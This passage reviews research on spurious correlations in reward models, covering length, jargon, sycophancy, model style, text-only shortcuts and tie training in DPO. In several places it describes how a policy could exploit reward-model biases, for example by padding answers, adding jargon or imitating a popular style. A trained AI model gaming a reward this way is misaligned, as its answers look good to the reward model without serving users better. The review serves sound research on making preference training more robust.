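Much of the memorisation was of easy pairs, in which the user clearly preferred one answer. Training on such a pair greatly improved the prediction for it, but models that had not seen the pair did little better on it than on pairs in which the preference was slight. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity. They think a good reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise the difficult exceptions.

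On PRISM, the training method may explain part of this result, because the loss required a wider score gap when the user's ratings were further apart. The loss for Community Alignment had no such term, and strength of preference was still the best predictor of CM. However, the researchers could estimate it only from prompts that several users had answered.

The models also stored cues specific to each dataset. On PRISM, the strongest predictor of CM was which language models had written the two answers. The reward models weren't given these models' names, so they must have responded to differences in style. The reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' own, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. When a user went against this ranking and chose an answer from an unpopular model, predictions were moderately worse if the pair was in the training set and much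 worse if it wasn't.

On Community Alignment, predictions for left-out users were especially poor for people with no education beyond secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or choice of topics. Almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education.

The models relied too heavily on length and compliance when they judged unseen pairs, favouring longer, more complex answers and answers that did what the user asked. To fit the training set, they had to memorise the cases in which users preferred a short answer or a refusal. An analysis of the model's internal features on PRISM supported this. Among the pairs with the highest CM, the preferred answers were brief, and some were a single word.

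### Which patterns belong to the sample

Length, compliance and model style correlate with preference in the population these datasets sample, since they helped to predict the choices of people outside the training set. Recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't remove these correlations.

The details that the models memorised about particular pairs are specific to the sample. If a model memorises that one user chose a one-word reply, its prediction improves for that pair and hardly any other. The same is true of the extra confidence on easy pairs. Such memorisation contributes to the gap between sample and population, but it is broader than a chance correlation because it doesn't require a feature that recurs across pairs.

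The recruitment effect is harder to classify. Whenever the researchers left out one group of users, most of the other second-round users stayed in the training set, so a preference shared by the whole round should have carried over to the members left out. Predictions may have been poor because second-round users disagreed with one another, or because they were too few to learn from, at only about 14% of users. Leaving out the entire second round would give a clearer answer.

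The population correlations are probably the greater danger for reward training, because a policy can easily exploit them by writing longer answers or imitating a popular model's style.

### Exaggerating one feature at a time

Correlations in ordinary preference pairs don't show which feature a reward model responds to. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used counterfactual pairs to separate five features from the rest of the answer: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and *sycophancy* (excessive agreement with the user).

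For each feature, a language model rewrote one answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate that feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. Because both versions in each pair had been rewritten, any accidental changes caused by rewriting had less effect on the comparison. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on a preference dataset from the developer Skywork. They also tested three commercial language models as judges. Overall, the models chose the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance.

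Some of the reward models' strong preferences matched people's. The models chose the version with a list up to 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, so the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs. Sycophancy was a particular problem for the commercial judges, which chose the more flattering version 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer had a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's. The researchers conclude that reward models may turn small imbalances in the training data into strong preferences.

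The imbalance for jargon may be partly chance. If k of the 2,500 pairs differ in a feature, the standard error of its win rate is about 50/√k percentage points. A win rate of 65.5% is more than two standard errors above 50% if k exceeds about 40, while a win rate of 54.4% meets that threshold only if k is above 500.

A high preference rate also doesn't prove that a reward model has amplified an imbalance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.544/0.456), or 0.18. A reward model that gave jargon this bonus would match the training data. But if two versions of an answer were otherwise equal, the one with jargon would score higher every time, and the preference rate would be 100% because the test counts only which score is higher. The result still matters for training, since a policy can collect this small bonus by adding jargon to every answer.

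To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them further on new pairs. They made these from pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, using GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The preferred answer and the label stayed the same. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that the training data wouldn't be too different from normal conversations.

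Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average score on the benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

The increases are overcorrections. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in losing answers, so adding too many teaches the model that the feature is bad. If answers with lists win 65.5 of every 100 pairs in which only one answer has a list, adding 31 new pairs per 100 lowers their win rate to 50%. But 50% isn't the right target when people have good reason to prefer a list. Developers need human judgements of the counterfactual pairs to decide how many to add.

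### Removing a bias after training

*One Bias After Another* examines five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2 at the time. One experiment uses school maths problems from GSM8K, each with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a longer version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias would prefer the short and long correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

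An older reward model, based on the DeBERTa language model, did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models did worse in that case. Their developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected, so that a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one.

The five models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. An answer's position in a list of options affected its score too. In another test, which used only questions that a reward model could evaluate correctly by itself, the models favored the user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

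The reward models' scores also depended on whose style an answer resembled, measured by how typical the answer was of each of ten language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. This is similar to the effect of model identity in PRISM, although these reward models were trained on different data.

Some of the biases can be removed without retraining. To correct for length, the researchers averaged a reward model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, then took the difference between the averages as the direction for length. If p is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the activation for a new answer, the corrected activation is

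h′ = h − (p · h)p.

The corrected representation h′ does not vary along p. If the last layer computes the reward as w · h, the correction is equivalent to replacing w with w − (p · w)p. The method therefore needs a set of contrasting examples but no new preference labels.

It worked for length, uncertainty and, in some of the models, position. The DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the Skywork model based on Llama 8B, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. This model had penalised length in the maths experiment even though its rewards rose with length overall, so pushing the overall correlation to zero would have made that penalty worse.

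Correcting all three biases together reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. This 0.8-point loss is well below the 5 percentage points the paper treats as acceptable, though that threshold is lenient, since about the same margin separated the top five models on the leaderboard. When reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each GSM8K problem, correcting for length alone raised accuracy slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

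Sycophancy and model style were harder to correct. Removing the direction for agreement with the user also made the reward models less likely to accept correct suggestions, or made them worse in other ways. Removing a direction helps only if the model represents the bias separately from the information it needs to judge the answer, and that information includes agreement with a user who is right.

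### Judging answers about images without the image

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that judge answers to questions about images. These models are supposed to compare the text with the image, but the researchers found that the text alone was enough to predict most training labels.

They trained an eight-billion-parameter model separately on three datasets, then tested each version on all three.

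| Training set | How its pairs were made | Accuracy on its own test split | Average accuracy on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V compared answers | 87.1% | 79.3% |
| POVID | False details added to correct answers | 100.0% | 53.9% |
| RLHF-V | People corrected a model's errors | 87.0% | 71.3% |

Reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the others. Removing the images from both training and testing reduced accuracy on the original dataset by only 1.2 percentage points. Models trained with images lost just 2.8 points when tested without them.

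In POVID, the false details often described things that the question hadn't asked about. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its irrelevant details, without checking whether they were true. Length explains only some of the problem. The longer answer was preferred 31.5% of the time in POVID and 67.8% in RLHF-V, but models given only text remained accurate on test sets balanced for length.

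Li and colleagues measured how much these text shortcuts affected the ordinary models by splitting each unfamiliar test set into pairs that a text-only model judged correctly and pairs it got wrong. The ordinary models were, on average, 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the second group.

More data from the same source made almost no difference to accuracy. Cutting VLFeedback from about 79,000 instructions to 3,000 lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 86.3% on its own test split and from 79.3% to 78.8% on the other datasets. The text shortcuts are therefore mainly population correlations, created by the way the pairs were made. Some of the drop between datasets may instead occur because their labels come from different judges with different standards.

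The researchers' remedy is to give more weight to pairs that a text-only model finds difficult. They train such a model alongside the main one and weight each pair by

Lₜ / (L + Lₜ),

where L is the main model's loss on the pair and Lₜ is the text-only model's. Suppose the main model gives the preferred answer an 80% chance of winning, so that L is 0.22. If the text-only model gives it 95%, the weight is 0.19. If the text-only model gives it 30%, the weight is 0.84, and the pair counts about four and a half times as much.

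Reweighting raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the original dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also made the reward models better at choosing answers. On a general test of image understanding, a language model scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 when the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V chose the best of 64 answers, and 44.5 when the reweighted version chose.

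However, the reweighting method needs training pairs in which the text is misleading. A text-only model judged 99.5% of POVID's test pairs correctly, so a dataset like POVID contains few such pairs. Reweighting can also give more influence to pairs with wrong labels, because these can be hard to predict from text.

### Testing where reward models disagree

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. These pairs come from the same population as the training data, so they don't expose spurious correlations that hold throughout that population. The model trained on POVID had a perfect score on its own test split but was the worst of the three models on other data.

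Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out entire groups of users or response models. For PRISM, developers could remove every answer by several of the 21 language models from the training set and test the reward model on those answers. This would show whether the reward model had learned anything beyond the styles of the remaining models.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, propose choosing test pairs on which reward models disagree. Their method, PMDC, starts with a large set of prompts and answers that have no labels. It rescales each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and answers a₁ and a₂, it then calculates

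D = |[A(a₁) − A(a₂)] − [B(a₁) − B(a₂)]|.

For every two reward models, PMDC selects the ten pairs of answers on which the models' score margins differ most, and asks a judge which answer in each pair is better. If one model puts the first answer 0.3 ahead and the other puts it 0.4 behind, the difference is 0.7. The researchers compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts with five answers each, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. They needed 450 judgements, compared with 10,000 to label every possible pair.

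The resulting ranking was very different from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led that benchmark in *One Bias After Another*, came last and agreed with the judge on only 24.9% of its pairs. An older and larger Skywork model came first with 91.6%. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers repeated the process with other prompts and answers. Choosing ten pairs at random for every two reward models gave much less stable results.

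These percentages don't measure accuracy on ordinary pairs. When two reward models prefer different answers, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the average must be close to 50%; for the ten models it is 49.9%. A model can also do badly because of a few extreme scores, which PMDC is designed to find and which affect the rescaling. These cases still matter for reward training because it pushes a policy toward answers with extreme scores.

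The judge's preferences may have influenced the ranking. In some of the published examples, a reward model preferred a short answer and the judge preferred a more detailed one. This would fit the newer Skywork model's tendency to penalise length, but it could also reflect the judge's preferences, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges differ from people most on length and vagueness. In a check on 200 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time, which makes a large effect from the judge's preferences less likely.

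PMDC can also miss a shortcut that all the reward models share. If two models give lists the same undeserved bonus, the bonus cancels out in D. Five of the ten models come from Skywork, so some shared faults are likely. Counterfactual pairs with human judgements can expose these faults, because they don't depend on a difference between reward models.

Luo and colleagues also trained one reward model on 4,500 of the selected pairs. Its score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. It improved in maths and in handling ties but got worse in safety and in keeping to the subject. They don't report a comparison with 4,500 randomly chosen pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from selecting disagreements.

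## Hotel recommendations and training on tied pairs

Moya and colleagues trace reliance on spurious features to the training distribution, so more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't remove it. In their main demonstration, a language model that recommends hotels is influenced by details such as lobby size. They propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers with random labels, to the training data.

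Their mathematics supports a narrower claim, that training on unlimited data leaves weight on a spurious feature only under certain conditions. The simplest version of their assumptions doesn't meet those conditions.

### DPO as logistic regression

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can do without a separate reward model because the policy itself implies a reward for every answer. Suppose a policy maximises reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. Its probabilities then satisfy

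R(s, a) = β · ln(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) + a constant for the state,

where π(a | s) is the policy's probability of giving answer a and π₀(a | s) is the starting model's. The constant cancels in the difference between two rewards in the same state. DPO puts this difference, called the *margin* m, into the Bradley-Terry loss −ln σ(m). Training lowers the loss by making winners more likely, and losers less likely, than they were under the starting model.

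Moya and colleagues study a simplified policy in which an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. Let w be the change in the weights since the start of training, and let Δ be the winner's features minus the loser's. The margin is then m = β(w · Δ), so DPO becomes logistic regression on feature differences.

The features fall into two groups. *Causal features* determine how good an answer is. *Spurious features* may predict the label in training, but people's preferences would stay the same if only those features changed. The subscripts c and s below stand for causal and spurious.

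### The optimum with unlimited data

At the minimum of the average loss, the gradient is zero, so E[(1 − σ(m))Δ] = 0. For small margins, 1 − σ(m) is close to ½ − m/4. The error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. Substituting this approximation gives

Σw = (2/β)μ,

where μ = E[Δ] is the average feature difference and Σ = E[ΔΔᵀ] contains the average products of the differences. Both describe the training population, and the number of pairs doesn't appear.

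A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. With *mean bias*, winners have more of the feature than losers on average (μ_s is not zero). With *correlation leakage*, differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in a causal feature, so the spurious feature gets some of the weight meant for the causal one. Moya and colleagues prove that if either condition holds, the optimum "generically" gives some weight to spurious features.

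### A check with two features

The word "generically" excludes some cases, and a small example shows which ones. This check is independent of the paper and uses only its equation for the optimum. Take one causal and one spurious feature, scale both so that their average squared difference is 1, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. The equation becomes

w_c + ρw_s = (2/β)μ_c and ρw_c + w_s = (2/β)μ_s.

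Solving for the spurious weight gives

w_s = (2/β) · (μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

The table applies this to four populations in which winners lead by 0.6 on the causal feature. It leaves out the common factor 2/β.

| Population | ρ | μ_s | Causal weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Leakage only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Both, unequal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
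| Both, cancelling | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the last row, the spurious feature has zero weight even though winners have more of it and it correlates with the causal feature. This happens whenever μ_s = ρμ_c.

For Moya and colleagues, "generically" means outside a set of measure zero. Exact cancellation would have probability zero if μ and Σ were drawn independently from a continuous range, but the same process produces both. Suppose people judge only the causal feature, and the spurious difference is on average ρ times the causal difference. Winners that lead by μ_c on the causal feature then lead by ρμ_c on the spurious one, which is the condition for a zero weight.

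If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with causal features alone, the result doesn't depend on small margins either. The true weights, which are zero on every spurious feature, predict the correct win probability for every pair, so no other weights have a lower average loss. Bombari and Mondelli's result for unpenalised linear regression is similar.

The exception therefore covers a natural reading of the paper's assumptions, but it requires the policy's causal features to contain everything that affects the label, which is unlikely in practice. Suppose people judge an answer's true quality, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the causal feature and 0.6 with a spurious feature. If the errors in the two measures are independent, ρ is 0.48. If everything is also normally distributed, the optimal causal and spurious weights are in the ratio 0.67 to 0.28. The spurious feature gets weight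 because it carries information about quality that the causal feature lacks. A similar problem arises if the two features have a curved relationship, or if people do respond to the spurious feature.

The paper's linear experiments include three ways of generating data. In the first, feature differences come from a normal distribution with an arbitrary mean, so the two mechanisms need not cancel. In the second, the features are correlated but labels depend only on the causal ones. In the third, labels depend on both causal and spurious features. The learned spurious weights were close to the theory's predictions in the first case, and in the third after a correction for large margins.

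In the second case, where the weights should cancel, the spurious weight rose early in training, overshot and then drifted down. It was still above the prediction at the end of training, after 15,000 steps on 10,000 pairs. Moya and colleagues attribute this gap to margins too large for the approximation. The rise and fall also fits the two-feature calculation. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to μ, so the spurious weight grows ρ times as fast as the causal one, and later steps have to remove it.

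### Shift error and estimation error

To study deployment, Moya and colleagues apply a version of the general error split to DPO. Let J(w) be the average of ln σ(m) in the distribution of use Q, so that higher values are better. Write w_Q for the best weights in Q, w_P for the best weights in the training population and ŵ for the weights learned from n pairs. The loss in performance is

J(w_Q) − J(ŵ) = [J(w_Q) − J(w_P)] + [J(w_P) − J(ŵ)].

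The first bracket is the *shift term*, which doesn't depend on n. The second is the *estimation term*. Its upper bound depends on

Γ = 2β√(2(d + ln(1/δ)) / n) + B√λ,

where d is the number of features, δ is the allowed chance of failure, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights and B limits their size. With ten features, β = 1, δ = 0.05, B = 1 and λ = 0.0001, Γ falls from 0.73 at 200 pairs to 0.056 at 50,000. Without the penalty, it would keep falling towards zero.

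If the average causal difference stays the same after deployment, the first-order change in J is (β/2) · w_s · (change in μ_s). A spurious weight is therefore harmless as long as the correlation holds. If the correlation disappears, the feature stops helping the model and adds noise to its choices. If the correlation reverses, the feature does as much harm on average as it did good in training.

The split doesn't prove that the shift term is large. If w_s is zero and people judge answers by the same causal features in both distributions, w_P is also the best choice in Q and the shift term is zero.

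Moya and colleagues tested the split with five causal and five spurious features, a correlation of 0.75 and training sets of 200 to 50,000 pairs. They reversed the sign of the spurious features in the test distribution. As the training data grew, accuracy rose slightly in the training distribution but levelled off just below 50% in the test distribution.

This is hard to explain if the spurious features merely followed the causal ones linearly and on the same scale. Even a heavily penalised model would then stay above 50%, because it would always give the causal features more weight. The labels in this experiment came from causal features alone, so the spurious features probably tracked the labels more directly. The experiment shows that a shift error can persist regardless of the amount of data, but not that every correlation between causal and spurious features produces one.

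### Labelling equal answers at random

A tie here is a pair of answers with the same causal features but different spurious ones. Tie training adds such pairs to the ordinary *strict pairs*, in which one answer is better. Developers either choose each tie's winner at random or include the pair twice with opposite labels. They don't need to change the DPO loss.

Opposite labels push the model towards giving tied answers equal scores, because a wrong prediction raises the loss more than a right one lowers it. If the model scores two tied answers equally, its loss is 0.69 under either label. If it scores one higher by a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 when the label agrees and 1.31 when it doesn't. The average, 0.81, is higher than 0.69, so training reduces the margin. The causal features are equal, so training can only reduce the margin by changing the spurious weights.

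In the equation for the optimum, random labels make the average difference in tied pairs zero, so ties add nothing to μ. They do add to the spurious part of Σ. Let α be the share of strict pairs, λ₀ the average squared spurious difference in strict pairs and σ² the same quantity in ties. If all spurious features have equal variance, and under a further stability condition, Moya and colleagues prove that tie training multiplies the size of the spurious weights by at most

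αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²).

With 75% strict pairs and a variance ratio σ²/λ₀ of 5, the formula gives 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375. With 90% strict pairs, it gives 0.64. In simulations with 8,000 pairs, the measured reductions matched the formula when between 50% and 100% of the pairs were strict.

The two-feature example gives a more exact answer. There, tie training multiplies the spurious weight by

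α(1 − ρ²) / (α(1 − ρ²) + (1 − α)σ²).

With the same 75% share and a variance of 5, this is 0.375 when ρ is 0, 0.31 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.012 when ρ is 0.99. Ties help most when the features are almost inseparable, because strict pairs then contain very little evidence about which feature matters.

Balanced ties pull the feature's weight towards zero whether it is positive or negative, which avoids the overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues saw with counterfactual pairs. Ties would still do harm if the feature were a legitimate part of quality.

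### A neural network and a hotel adviser

Moya and colleagues then tested models whose features are not specified in advance. In one experiment, they passed causal and spurious features through a random nonlinear function and trained a small neural network on the result. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, a network trained on strict pairs chose the better answer only about 25% of the time. Accuracy stayed at about that level as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

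When ties made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy under reversal rose to about 70%, but only once the set had about 32,000 pairs. The accuracy gap between pairs where the spurious features pointed to the better answer and pairs where they pointed to the worse one fell from about 0.7 to 0.45. Accuracy on the training distribution hardly changed.

The hotel test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, trained to choose between two invented hotels. A hotel's value depended on features such as price, distance and rating. The spurious details included the building's age, last renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In training, these details correlated at about 0.99 with the hotel's value. The ties were pairs of hotels with nearly equal value.

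| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With ties that differ strongly in spurious details | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious details | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The third row controls for the amount of training data. The models trained on ties as well as strict pairs saw more data than the first model, and the extra training alone might have helped. Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the 10-percentage-point advantage under reversal must come from the larger spurious differences.

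The control also leaves a good deal unexplained. The less informative ties raised accuracy under reversal by 13 points and gave almost the full gain when the correlation was removed. Even small spurious differences may be useful, but extra training steps could account for some of the improvement. Adding the same number of strict pairs instead would be a better test. Moya and colleagues could reply that more strict pairs didn't help the neural network, but that was a different model and task.

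The model trained with informative ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. This could happen even if the model hadn't learned the opposite rule. If the reversed details track a hotel's value exactly, a model that relies on them slightly will have a smaller margin on every pair but still choose the better hotel. Random details sometimes make it choose the worse hotel when the two are close in value.

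### Other explanations for the hotel result

The model's spurious preferences in the hotel test could plausibly come from the finite sample, even if the best weight in the population is zero. At a correlation of 0.99, the causal and spurious features rarely disagree. In the two-feature example, this correlation multiplies the sampling variance of the spurious weight by 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. It therefore takes about 50,000 pairs to estimate that weight as precisely as 1,000 pairs would if the features were uncorrelated. The hotel test doesn't show by itself that the model would have kept its spurious preferences with unlimited data.

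One weakness of sampling error as an explanation is that it would make the spurious weight negative as often as positive. A model with a negative weight would do better when the correlation was reversed, but the hotel model did much worse. The neural network's flat accuracy is also evidence against sampling error. The standard error of a weight should fall by a factor of eight between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs, so an error due to chance should have shrunk visibly.

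Slow optimisation would give the error a consistent direction. In the two-feature example with ρ = 0.99, gradient descent fits the sum of the two weights 199 times faster than their difference. Even when the optimum puts all the weight on the causal feature, training first splits it almost equally between the two, then shifts it to the causal feature very slowly. A language model trained briefly could therefore end up with a large spurious weight, and a penalty on large weights has a similar effect.

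Tie training helps in all three cases, so its success doesn't show which one applies. Suppose that a quarter of the pairs are ties with a spurious variance of 5 and that ρ is 0.99 in the rest. Any spurious weight at the population optimum shrinks to about 1% of its former size. The data also contain about 64 times as much information about that weight, and the slowest part of gradient descent speeds up about 40-fold. These gains are useful to a developer who only wants a more reliable model. Researchers could test whether adding ordinary comparisons would also work by repeating the hotel test with much larger training sets and longer training.

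### Whether anyone can recognise a tie

Tie training requires an unusually easy change to the dataset, though a sceptic might say that weakening the correlation this way hardly solves the problem. Developers could instead collect pairs in which the better answer has less of a spurious feature. Each such pair would reduce the spurious weight more than a tie does, but developers would have to name and measure the feature first. Ties work on any spurious feature that differs between the two answers, so a varied collection of ties may correct shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

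A more serious difficulty is judging whether two answers are equally good. Moya and colleagues point out that exact equality isn't necessary, and they used near-ties in both the neural-network and hotel tests. Random labels also offer some protection, because a grader's small preference doesn't affect which answer wins. If graders instead had to choose the slightly better of two similar answers, spurious features could easily sway them, and the winners would tend to have more of those features.

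Graders still decide which pairs count as ties, so a consistent bias in their judgments can affect training. Suppose they treat one unit of flattery as worth 0.2 units of helpfulness. Two answers will look equal to them when one has an extra unit of flattery and is 0.2 units less helpful. Training on such ties moves the model towards the same bias, because the model is indifferent between the two answers only when its weights on flattery and helpfulness satisfy w_s = 0.2w_c.

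Tie training can therefore reduce a model's reliance on flattery to the level in the graders' most careful judgements, but no further. This is still useful if the strict labels come from quick judgements and the ties from slower ones. The method helps when a model learns a spurious correlation from accurate labels, but much less when the labels themselves are wrong.

### Choosing which ties to add

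*Selective Tie Learning*, a paper from October 2026 by three of the same researchers and a new co-author, asks which ties are worth training on. A tie pushes the spurious weights by

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · (spurious difference),

where m is the model's margin between the two tied answers. If the model is already indifferent, m is zero and the tie has no effect.

The paper measures reliance on spurious features by the average square of their contribution to the margin. It calculates each tie's *influence*, the amount by which adding that tie would reduce this measure. In a linear model, the predicted and actual reductions differed by only 4.2% overall. However, calculating influence requires knowing the spurious features and how the loss curves around its minimum.

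A method that takes less work is to run the trained model on the ties and select those with the largest margins in either direction. If spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the training data, a tie's expected effect is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), where m is its margin. A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 12 times the expected effect of one with a margin of 0.5.

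*Selective Tie Learning* uses a new version of the hotel test, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Each hotel's value includes a random amount that doesn't appear in its profile, and in 85% of cases seven spurious details follow the hotel's total value. The details therefore contain information that price, distance and rating don't. This is a clear case of a population correlation, because even a perfect learner with unlimited data would use the details.

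A second test uses real pairs of safe and unsafe replies, in which the safe reply is always preferred. The researchers inserted blue diamond emojis into both replies, usually more into the safe one. To create a tie, they removed all the emojis from a copy of the safe reply. In both tests, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 strict pairs and selected ties from a pool of 2,000. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, with ties selected by margin.

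| Test | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, correlation removed | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Selected and random ties add the same amount of data, so extra training can't explain the difference between those columns. The method that needs less computation did about as well as the influence calculation on hotels and better on emojis. In a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, 500 selected ties raised accuracy on reversed hotels to 62.6%, compared with 27.2% for random ties.

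Relying less on the spurious feature sometimes reduced accuracy on the original distribution. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy on data where the correlation still held fell from 96.1% to 92.6% for emojis and stayed at about 98% for hotels.

The timing of the ties also mattered. The results above come from models trained on strict pairs and ties together from the start. When the researchers instead continued training a finished model on the same mixture with all 2,000 ties, accuracy on reversed hotels reached only 80.2%. The model's average squared margin between equally good hotels rose from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas including ties from the start reduced it to 0.48. Accuracy improved even though the model was no less sensitive to the spurious details, so developers should measure both.

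Selecting by margin could backfire on natural data. The researchers built every tie by changing a known spurious attribute, so a large margin always indicated a shortcut. If people had judged the ties, some pairs would probably still differ in quality, and a good model might give those pairs the largest margins. Training on them with random labels would weaken its preference for better answers.

Building tied pairs from a known attribute also gives up much of the hoped-for protection against unnoticed shortcuts. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to construct a useful pool of ties without knowing the attribute. One possibility is to pair answers written for other prompts, but the paper's theory doesn't cover these pairs because the answers usually differ in causal features too.

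## Training on rewritten and mismatched answers

Developers can construct training pairs with combinations of features that the collection process would rarely produce, such as a long, well-formatted answer that is useless for its prompt. To do this, they can move an answer to a prompt it wasn't written for, or have a language model rewrite it.

### How added pairs change a correlation

Suppose a set has 100 preference pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and the longer answer wins in 70 of them. If the two answers appear in random order, the correlation between "the first answer is longer" and "the first answer wins" is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A Bradley-Terry model with length as its only feature would give the longer answer a bonus of ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

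Developers could add *length-reversed pairs*, in which the better answer is the shorter one. They might make these by cutting repetition from a good answer and padding a bad one. They could also add *neutral pairs*, which contain equally good answers of different lengths and count as half a win for each answer.

| Added to the 100 pairs | Longer answer wins | Correlation | Length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
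| Nothing | 70 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 100 pairs from the same population | 140 of 200 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 40 length-reversed pairs | 70 of 140 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 length-reversed pairs | 70 of 200 | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| 100 neutral pairs | 120 of 200 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 300 neutral pairs | 220 of 400 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The second row assumes that the 70% rate holds in the population, so further sampling only confirms it. Adding 40 reversed pairs removes the correlation because longer answers had 40 more wins than shorter ones. Adding more than 40 teaches the model to penalise length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports this kind of overcorrection. Neutral pairs, like the ties in the hotel test, can't overcorrect because they only dilute the correlation.

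### Answers moved to other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) build both kinds of pair from answers already in the dataset. Their method, the robust reward model (RRM), starts from a causal graph with two routes from a pair of answers to the preference label. A good reward model would use only the first route, which goes through a signal S that measures how much better one answer serves the prompt than the other. The second route goes through artefacts A, which depend on the answers alone and include length, bold text and stock opening phrases.

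Ordinary preference data can't always show whether a model does this. If S and A are perfectly correlated, a model that uses only S and a model that also uses A can agree on the probability for every pair. Both answers in a pair also respond to the same prompt, so a model can often pick the preferred answer without using the prompt.

RRM constructs new pairs in four steps:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own winner and loser plus the winners and losers from two other prompts.
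2. Form all 15 possible pairs from these six answers. One is the original pair.
3. Label the other 14. In eight of them, only one answer was written for the prompt, and that answer wins even if it lost its original comparison. In the remaining six, neither answer was written for the prompt, so the label is a tie.
4. Run an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs, and keep those on which its predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the label (1, 0 or 0.5).

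For the 100 pairs in the table, the first three steps would produce 800 pairs with one on-topic answer and 600 ties. On-topic and off-topic answers have the same mix of lengths, so the longer one would win about half of the 800. If ties count as half wins, the longer answer would win 770 of the 1,500 pairs, including the original 100, and the correlation would fall from 0.40 to 0.03.

That figure probably overstates the benefit. A reward model that learns to recognise relevance can predict the 800 pairs without changing the weight it puts on length. Its evidence about length would then come from the original pairs and the ties, where the longer answer wins 370 of 700, which leaves a length bonus of 0.11.

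The filter may restore much of the effect of the on-topic pairs. An off-topic answer passes the filter only if the ordinary model gives it at least a 20% chance of winning, and such answers probably have many of the artefacts the model favours. The surviving pairs would then work like length-reversed ones. Measurements of the final dataset fit this explanation. The winner was longer in about 60% of the original 700,000 pairs, but in the filtered set of 2.4 million, winners were slightly shorter than losers on average.

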